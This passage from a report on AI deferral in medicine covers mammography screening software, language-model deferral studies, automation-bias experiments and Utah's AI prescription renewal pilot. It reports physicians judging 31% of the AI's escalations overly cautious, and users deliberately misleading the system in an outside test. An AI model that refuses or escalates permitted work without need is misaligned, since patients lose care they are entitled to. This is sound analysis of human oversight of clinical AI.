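After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. The alerts led radiologists to 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the software group. More than half of the increase in the adjusted detection rate came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form that does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers detected was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

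Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each exam, so exams were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The software would have marked 59.4% of exams as normal in the group that used it and 53.3% in the other group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and for which radiologists read each exam. The unadjusted detection rates were closer than the adjusted ones, at 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it.

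PRAIM also estimated what would happen if nobody read the exams marked normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams marked normal in the software group. This estimate can't account for cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

### Guided deferral for medical reports

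Deferral systems built on language models have much less evidence behind them. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used a 13-billion-parameter model to read spinal MRI reports and decide whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at six levels of the lower spine. For each possible finding, the model generates its best reason for and against, then a conclusion and a probability. When the system defers, the reviewer receives this text as guidance.

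The system defers cases whose probability is closest to 50%. The researchers compared the model's stated probability with one from a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The calibration error was 0.27 for the stated probability and 0.01 for the probe. After further training of the model, average accuracy as the system deferred more and more cases was 98.8% with the stated probability and 99.7% with the probe. About 95% of the findings were absent, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored around 95%.

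Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, then judged the 30 least certain cases. Each participant answered first and saw the guidance only after disagreeing with the model. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

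This supports the idea that people can help on cases where the model is unsure. But no participant was told only that the model disagreed, so the written reasons may not have caused the improvement. Participants also had no chance to correct errors they shared with the model.

### The epilepsy prescribing system

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes MANANA, a system for children's epilepsy care in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. A language model reads a child's clinic notes and proposes three ranked drug combinations. Other copies of the model compare these proposals with the doctor's prescription and turn recurring errors into written instructions. The system learned from 50 patients without changing the model's weights.

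The system's confidence depends on agreement between five versions of its instructions. Each version's first proposal scores 0.85, its second 0.11 and its third 0.04, and the system takes a weighted average of these scores across versions. If the versions have equal weight, and four rank a drug first while one ranks it second, the system's confidence in that drug is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.11 = 0.70$.

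The researchers tested the system on other patients from the same group of children (cohort A) and on a separately collected group (cohort B). The table shows how often the system's first choice matched the doctor's prescription.

| Cases the system keeps | Match, cohort A | Match, cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

Confidence separated the cases well. These figures imply that the system matched the doctor in only about 50% to 55% of the less confident half. But the study can't show whether a specialist would do better on deferred cases, because it used prescriptions from specialist centres as the right answers, and so counted the specialist as always right. A matching prescription may also reflect which drugs were available or affordable rather than which would work best.

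Rajesh and colleagues suggest that a clinic could set its threshold based on how many cases its specialists can review. They do not consider the system ready to prescribe autonomously and advise that a clinician check every recommendation.

### What carries over to language models

The principle of comparing the model with the reviewer applies to any model with a confidence score, but the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers.

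| System | Model | Does the rule compare model and reviewer? | Have people used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Image classifiers | Yes | No, simulated on old cases |
| Mammography decision referral | Image classifier | Yes, when setting thresholds | Yes, but they read every exam |
| Guided deferral | Language model | No | Yes, 20 non-specialists |
| Epilepsy prescribing | Language model | No | No, tested on old cases |

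CoDoC could work with a language model on yes/no questions if the hospital has past cases with known answers and independent human decisions. Screening programmes routinely collect such data, but few records show whether a free-text answer or a prescription was right. Language models also tend to give the same few confidence values, so CoDoC has fewer scores at which to compare the model with clinicians.

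Experiments with two AI systems suggest that the principle carries over to text. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, combined a specialized text classifier with GPT-5-nano to detect drug side effects in 500 sentences. The classifier scored 0.911 and GPT-5-nano 0.765 on a measure that balances misses and false alarms. Sending 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano raised the score to 0.928, compared with 0.921 for a fixed confidence threshold. That 0.007 difference is small for a test of this size.

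Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, used a language model to judge lung nodules from written descriptions. The model decided 76.5% of cases and deferred the rest to an image classifier. They also proved that the model's calibration error puts an upper bound on such a system's excess error. But a rule like theirs, which defers only when the model's confidence is low, doesn't check whether the second decider is better on those cases.

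How much a hospital can gain from a model depends on how often the model is right when the doctors are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared a language model with medical experts on 200 cases. The experts were wrong on 38, and the model made the same wrong diagnosis on 10 of these. The model could therefore have been right on at most 28 of the experts' errors, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 81% to at most 95%. The experts were more accurate than the model overall, so the real limit was probably lower.

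### When staffing sets the threshold

Reviewers can often take only a fixed number of cases, and they are most useful on those where they reduce the expected error most. If the model's confidence is the only information available, the system can defer the least confident cases, up to the number reviewers can take. The confidence threshold then depends on staffing rather than on an acceptable error rate.

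Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day and its reviewers can take 200. Assume the reviewers make no mistakes, and the model is right on 97% of the 800 easy cases and 60% of the 200 hard ones. If the model is calibrated, sending cases with confidence below 0.80 to review catches all the hard cases and leaves 24 errors among the easy ones.

If the model is overconfident and gives 120 of the hard cases a confidence of 0.85, only 80 cases reach the reviewers. They have time for 120 more, but 72 errors get through. A manager who looked only at the short queue might think the model was doing well.

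If the model is instead underconfident and gives 300 of the easy cases a confidence of 0.75, the queue grows to 500. Reviewers who take cases in order of arrival will see about 80 hard cases and 120 easy ones. The hospital can then either use the model's answers for the remaining 300 cases, which lets about 68 errors through, or make those patients wait.

Deferring the 200 least confident cases would solve both problems here, because the hard cases still have the lowest confidence. But a fixed number of reviews doesn't limit the error rate. On a day with 400 hard cases, half would go unreviewed, and about 98 of the 800 accepted answers would be wrong. On such days, the hospital would need extra reviewers or a way to delay cases to keep errors within a tolerance.

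The share of cases automated also overstates the time saved, because deferred cases tend to take longer. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams marked normal and 67 seconds on the others. Automating the 59% of exams marked normal would therefore have saved only about 46% of the radiologists' reading time.

### Do people judge deferred cases as they would alone?

Simulations such as those of CoDoC and decision referral assume that clinicians would decide deferred cases as they did before the system existed. Leibig and colleagues explain that this assumption let them avoid modelling how people and AI affect each other, and Dvijotham and colleagues list it as a limitation.

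Deferral changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees, even if the model's answer stays hidden. If radiologists in PRAIM had read only the exams the model did not mark normal, the share of exams with a detected cancer would have risen from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. The radiologists might have become more alert, called back more women or tired sooner from reading so many difficult images.

Deferral can still help after such changes if the reviewer has a large advantage over the model. In the four-way example, where the model is unsure and reviewers are reliable, reviewers err on 10% of cases, and deferral would still help if that rate tripled. Where the model is fairly sure but reviewers do better, a rise in their error rate from 2% to just over 10% would be enough to make deferral harmful.

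Once the system is running, if the hospital later learns the right answers to deferred cases, it can check whether reviewers still outperform the model on them. It also needs a random sample of accepted cases to check the error rate, and it can use the same sample to test whether reviewers would now do better than the model on those cases, as long as they don't see the model's answers. Mixing the sampled cases into the normal queue would make it harder for reviewers to tell which cases the system had deferred.

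## How reviewers respond to a model's advice and to its silence

Simulations of deferral usually reuse decisions that people made without the system. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a typical example, in which Dutch researchers applied a rule based on AI confidence to more than 40,000 past mammograms. The rule would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many cancers they detected, provided that they read the remaining mammograms as they had before. But experiments in which people work with a model show that its advice changes their decisions, and that telling them the model has withheld its advice can change their decisions too.

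### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and disregard other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The EU's AI Act now mentions it by name. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

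The review describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

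| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

A later mammography study, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), measured errors of omission. Radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On such cases, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. The AI's failure to flag a cancer apparently made radiologists less likely to find it themselves.

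A confident wrong answer makes errors of commission more likely because it gives the reviewer no reason to check. Language models may make this worse because they write fluently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes this as plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify.

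Rare errors weaken the incentive to check. Suppose checking an answer takes three minutes. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer finds one error per 15 minutes of checking. If it is wrong 1% of the time, finding one takes five hours. A reviewer who then stops checking will seldom notice any consequences. The mammography experiments did not vary the error rate, so they don't show how strong this effect is. In the Dratsch experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

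Deferral can make both problems worse in the advisory design, where a person decides every case. When the system withholds low-confidence advice, the remaining advice is wrong less often, but its errors come with high confidence. In the diagnostic simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a doctor who checked every accepted diagnosis would have found about one error in 90 cases.

### Wrong advice from a language model

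Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for errors of commission among physicians using a language model. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model.

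Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were still right. If the whole adjusted difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. However, the trial had no group without a model, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how far physicians fell below what they would have scored alone.

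Evidence from real consultations is less alarming, though it concerns copying in general rather than how doctors respond to wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong suggestion.

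*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models use written cases. A doctor with a real patient has more to lose from a mistake and can ask further questions, but has less time to check.

### When the model withholds part of its advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether withholding wrong advice prevents this harm. They used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, each of which could involve pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the diagnoses. The model, which used images and records and was not a language model, scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100 in every case, for a total of 135 scores.

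Each of the 259 clinicians assessed nine cases, the first three without the model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a deferral message in place of the scores most likely to mislead. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses. The 28 scores they withheld were right about 10% of the time, and the 107 they always showed were right 91% of the time. The table covers decisions on the 28 conditions whose scores were mostly wrong. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first column.

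| | No model | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The accuracies of 66% and 64% given earlier come from the first version, where accuracy with wrong scores was 56%, so the pattern is the same in both versions.

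Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without a model, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those scores. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in these patients, so outcomes can be worse even when accuracy is similar.

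The researchers offer two explanations. Despite the instructions, clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the model found no sign of the condition. This would resemble an error of omission, with the lack of a warning treated as reassurance. They may also have given more weight to the conditions that still had a score, because those came to mind more easily. A patient with a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia might then receive diuretics but no antibiotics.

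The evidence for undertreatment is weaker than the evidence that wrong scores do harm. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was only one point lower with the deferral message than without the model. All clinicians also did the cases without the model before the others, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The researchers could have separated these effects by having one group do all nine cases without the model.

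The online cases also lacked the pressure of real clinical work, and the deferral mechanism was close to ideal. A real system can't check the diagnosis before deciding whether to defer, so it would show more wrong scores and withhold more right ones. Clinicians would do worse in both cases. On the 107 mostly right scores, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% with deferral.

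Weighting the two sets of results by the number of scores gives an overall treatment accuracy of about 73% without the model, 75% with every score and 77% with deferral. Deferral therefore seems to have helped on average, though it did not prevent the increase in missed treatments. These estimates are rough because they combine results from separate statistical models.

### When the model withholds its whole answer

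*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result on a simpler task. In the study, 198 members of the public judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. A deferral rule had selected all 80 images for human judgement. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The participants did not know that the model had deferred on every image.

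| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper. Participants did best when they knew only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message as a sign that an image was difficult and concentrated harder. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, but their accuracy did not improve.

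The two studies differ in more than the participants' expertise. In the wildlife task, each image needed only one answer, so participants had no other scores to distract them from a deferral. The clinicians had to judge up to three conditions with scores for only some of them. Bondi and colleagues also reported accuracy without separating missed animals from false alarms, so a shift like the one among clinicians could have gone unnoticed.

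Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, because the same images were difficult for both people and the model. Where the model was right, 69.6% of participants' answers already agreed with it, which left little for its advice to improve. Where it was wrong, only 44.9% agreed, so its advice could mislead many of the rest. Participants were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

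These figures allow an estimate of when advice is worth showing. If right advice raises accuracy by $g$ and wrong advice lowers it by $l$, advice that is right with probability $p$ changes accuracy on average by

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l, \qquad \text{which is positive when} \qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

For the wildlife images, the model's prediction would have to be right at least $8.7/(5.1+8.7) = 63\%$ of the time for showing it to help. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so withholding those predictions was the better choice. In the respiratory study, scores that were mostly right raised treatment accuracy by about 5 points and scores that were mostly wrong lowered it by about 12, so the same calculation gives a threshold of about 71%.

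Neither number is a general threshold, because the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that people respond to advice in the same way at every level of confidence. But it shows that advice can lower a reviewer's accuracy even when the advice is right more often than wrong.

### Showing the model's uncertainty

Some systems label doubtful advice so that reviewers can decide how much to rely on it. In the wildlife experiment, however, accuracy was about 3 points lower when participants saw both the model's prediction and a notice that it had deferred than when they saw only the notice.

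Uncertain advice from an AI also worsened performance in a study of 227 radiologists. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team conducted the study. The AI read chest X-rays better than most of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. He proposed that the AI read the cases on which it is confident, that clinicians read the rest, and that they see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

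More encouraging results came from a mammography study that Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference, which ended on 3 December 2026. Their system puts each AI prediction into one of three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative or an uncertain result, for which it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives these figures:

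| Reading | Sensitivity | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With uncertainty zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%, not 95%. Neither specificity nor the area under the curve, which measures the overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases, differed significantly between the three kinds of reading.

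The gain in sensitivity is large, but it may not carry over to screening. If only about two-thirds of unassisted all-clears were right, roughly half of the test mammograms must have shown cancer. In the German screening programme, radiologists found about six cancers per 1,000 women. People who expect cancer in half the images may respond to a warning differently from people who rarely see it. Bahl called for larger studies with more varied screening populations.

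The system warns radiologists about doubtful cases and also marks the other predictions as reliable. Part of the gain could therefore come from radiologists following good advice more often. This would counter automation neglect, but it could also make errors in predictions marked reliable harder to catch.

### Lists of diagnoses and written reasoning

Showing several possible diagnoses is another way to convey uncertainty, and conformal prediction does this when a case is unclear. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a related format, a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with that list, with a single GPT-4 diagnosis, with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning, or with no help.

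| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong leading diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% first, 80% anywhere in the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of diagnoses included the right one more often than the single answer did, but radiologists who saw the list did no better than those who saw one diagnosis. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, most of the radiologists who saw it still chose it. The explanations for each diagnosis may have made the first one more convincing, or the order may have suggested more certainty than GPT-4's accuracy justified.

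The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice are uncertain because they rest on few cases. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list of diagnoses, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave its reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. The rates also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

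A conformal prediction set might work better, because its length reflects the model's uncertainty. The experiment always showed five diagnoses, so it could not test this. Its results still suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume reviewers will weigh every diagnosis in a set, especially one ordered by probability.

Written reasoning brought the largest gain, but it apparently didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as without it. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of written reasoning disappeared among cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured reasoning.

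Results on explanations are also mixed in other settings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. A reviewer can check a written argument for a wrong diagnosis, but may also be persuaded by it.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the model's answer has at least considered the case independently. The guided-deferral study of spinal reports used this order. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared that order with the reverse. The trial used a version of GPT-4 built to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and list where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, used it on written cases and were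 randomly assigned to see the model's analysis before or after giving their own.

Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when they saw the model's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the last two scores was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

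This result doesn't show that seeing the model's answer first is safer. The model scored 87% on its own, so relying on it usually helped. Answering first is supposed to protect doctors when the model is wrong, but the trial did not report results for those cases separately. After consulting the model, doctors who had answered first improved their final diagnoses and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

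The order also affected the model. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model probably copied some of its diagnoses from the doctor, so its agreement was weak evidence that the doctor was right. A hospital can avoid this by generating the model's answer without the doctor's input and hiding it until the doctor has answered.

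Having reviewers answer before they see the model's diagnosis keeps it from influencing their initial judgement, but does not prevent the effects of the deferral itself. Reviewers still know that the case has low confidence unless the hospital conceals this.

### Training and experience

The Pakistani physicians did much worse with flawed recommendations even though they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

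Practical experience with these tools may help more. In the respiratory study, 78 clinicians said they had used a clinical decision support tool before and 181 said they had not. With the deferral message, missed treatments rose by 2 points among the experienced clinicians and by 13 points among the others. The experienced clinicians also recovered all the treatment accuracy they had lost when they saw wrong scores, while the others recovered a quarter of it.

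Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced clinicians were older and more often physicians. The researchers suggest formally training clinicians to keep considering a condition when the model defers on it. Participants in their study only had to answer one question correctly about what deferral means, which was evidently not enough to prevent the rise in missed treatments.

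## Prescription pilots and other clinical deployments

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has processed prescription renewals for real patients. In the pilot's first phase, a physician must approve each renewal, but the state plans to let the system act alone if it proves safe. People would then see only the requests the system hands over and a sample of the rest, as in the autonomous design described in the first section.

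### Confidence scores and written rules

The deferral rules in earlier sections mostly compare a confidence score with a threshold, as the German mammography software did. Utah's pilots rely mainly on written rules that send a case to a physician under stated conditions, such as when a laboratory result is missing or the patient reports bleeding.

Written rules are easier to inspect than scores. A regulator can read a rule and check the logs to see whether the system followed it. The rule also shows the reviewer what the problem is, which a low score doesn't.

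But rules cover only the problems that the people who wrote them foresaw. If the model misjudges a request that breaks no rule, the renewal goes out, however uncertain the model was. Rules also don't rank cases, so an operator who wants fewer errors has to write another rule rather than raise a threshold.

Some rules also depend on the model's judgement. Checking whether a drug is on a list requires none, but to check for signs of bleeding, the model has to recognise that a patient who describes stools that look like tar may be bleeding. If it doesn't, the rule is never applied and the error passes without review, much like a high-confidence error under a confidence threshold.

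### How the renewal pilot works

Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend specific regulations for a company so it can test an AI product. The office and the company Doctronic signed their *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025. It lets Doctronic issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control.

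A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a national prescription network. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests, and the system applies clinical guidelines. If the renewal seems appropriate, the prescription goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

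Part 3B of the agreement's Schedule B sets out how a request reaches a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. The system must also escalate a request automatically when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Under Part 2B, a newer prescription on record with a different dose or schedule also triggers escalation.

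The agreement refers to "thresholds" but specifies no confidence score and gives no numbers. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) also lists "clinical uncertainty" as a trigger without explaining how the system measures it. The documented triggers are therefore written conditions, some of which the model has to assess, though the system may also use a score internally.

If the system can't identify the patient or read the label, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. This is abstention rather than deferral, because no clinician takes over the request.

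The rules became more specific in May 2026, after doctors and pharmacists raised concerns about particular drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures before every renewal. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients taking these drugs would also need current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about day 90.

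### Are the first 250 counted by patient or by drug class?

Part 3C of the agreement divides physician review into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press reports gave a different account. Fortune (2026) wrote that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then 10% of later interactions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions per class, after which renewals in that class would become autonomous.

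The signed agreement makes clear that the count is of patients. It refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and mentions no separate count for drug classes. Any change to this would have to be made in writing.

The difference matters most for less common drugs. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 physician reviews before renewals in every class became autonomous. When all classes share one count, physicians may review very few renewals in some classes. If, hypothetically, 2% of the first 250 patients took a drug against blood clots, physicians would see five such patients. Even if all five renewals were correct, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The drug-specific rules proposed in May are therefore more useful for these patients than the pilot's overall results.

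### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, that physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it.

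The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians considered 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table converts these percentages into counts per 100 requests, assuming all 28 escalations were clinical.

| System's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 66 |
| Renew | First asks for more information, second agrees with the system | 4 |
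| Renew | Neither finds the renewal appropriate | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 9 |

If the system had acted alone, its coverage would have been 72%. About six of the 72 renewals would have gone out even though the first physician wanted more information, including two that neither physician found appropriate.

The triggers sorted requests well by these judgements. Physicians considered renewal appropriate in about 79 of the 100 requests, so renewing every request would have been wrong about 21% of the time. Only 3% of the system's own renewals were wrong by the same standard.

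Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. At most, this would turn the nine overly cautious escalations into renewals and raise coverage to 81%. But the new rules would have to separate those nine requests from the 19 that physicians wanted to see. Earlier results would also no longer apply directly, because the system would be accepting different cases.

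### What 250 reviews can establish

The zero-errors calculation from the section on guarantees gives the best result the first phase could achieve. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/250} = 1.2\%.$$

The true limit is higher, because only renewals count and the phase covers 250 patients, not 250 renewals. If each patient made one request and the system recommended renewal for 72% of them, physicians would review about 180 renewals. With no errors, the limit would be 1.7%. With five errors, a rate close to the 3% that neither physician found appropriate, it would be 5.8%.

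Some patients request several renewals, which provide less independent evidence than the same number of renewals for different patients. For example, a kidney problem that the system misses on one request may also affect that patient's next two.

After the second phase, the sample should be large enough to detect much rarer errors, but physicians then review renewals only after the patient may have received the drug. In the third phase, the monthly check's ability to detect errors depends on how many patients use the service. At a hypothetical 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50, fewer than the 59 error-free cases needed to rule out an error rate above 5%.

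All of these limits assume that the reviewers recognise every error.

### Why agreement does not establish safety

Doctronic's own physicians judged the cases from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a new symptom, or the patient leaves out a recent diagnosis, the physician may approve the renewal without knowing about it, just as the AI did. High agreement therefore shows that physicians would have made the same decision with the same information, but not that the information was sufficient.

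According to the state's memorandum, the Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full medical record may also show declining kidney function, low blood pressure, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The state concedes that this additional information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The reviewers also judged the system's decisions rather than making their own, so automation bias may have influenced them. In a better test, independent physicians would decide the same requests with access to the full record but without seeing the system's recommendation.

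The standard behind the 97% figure is especially lenient, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approves it. Suppose each physician independently recognises 70% of inappropriate renewals. The first would approve 30% of them, and the second would approve 30% of the remaining 70%, so 51% of the inappropriate renewals would count as appropriate.

The second review is reasonable because doctors often disagree, and a single objection does not prove an error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the 9% of queried renewals may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The second review doesn't help with errors that come from missing information, because both doctors saw the same file.

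Doctronic supported its proposal with its own earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so these results don't apply directly to renewals of long-term medication.

Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. An outside test found vulnerabilities when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, though the office considered the risk to typical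 users limited.

### Objections from doctors and the state's reply

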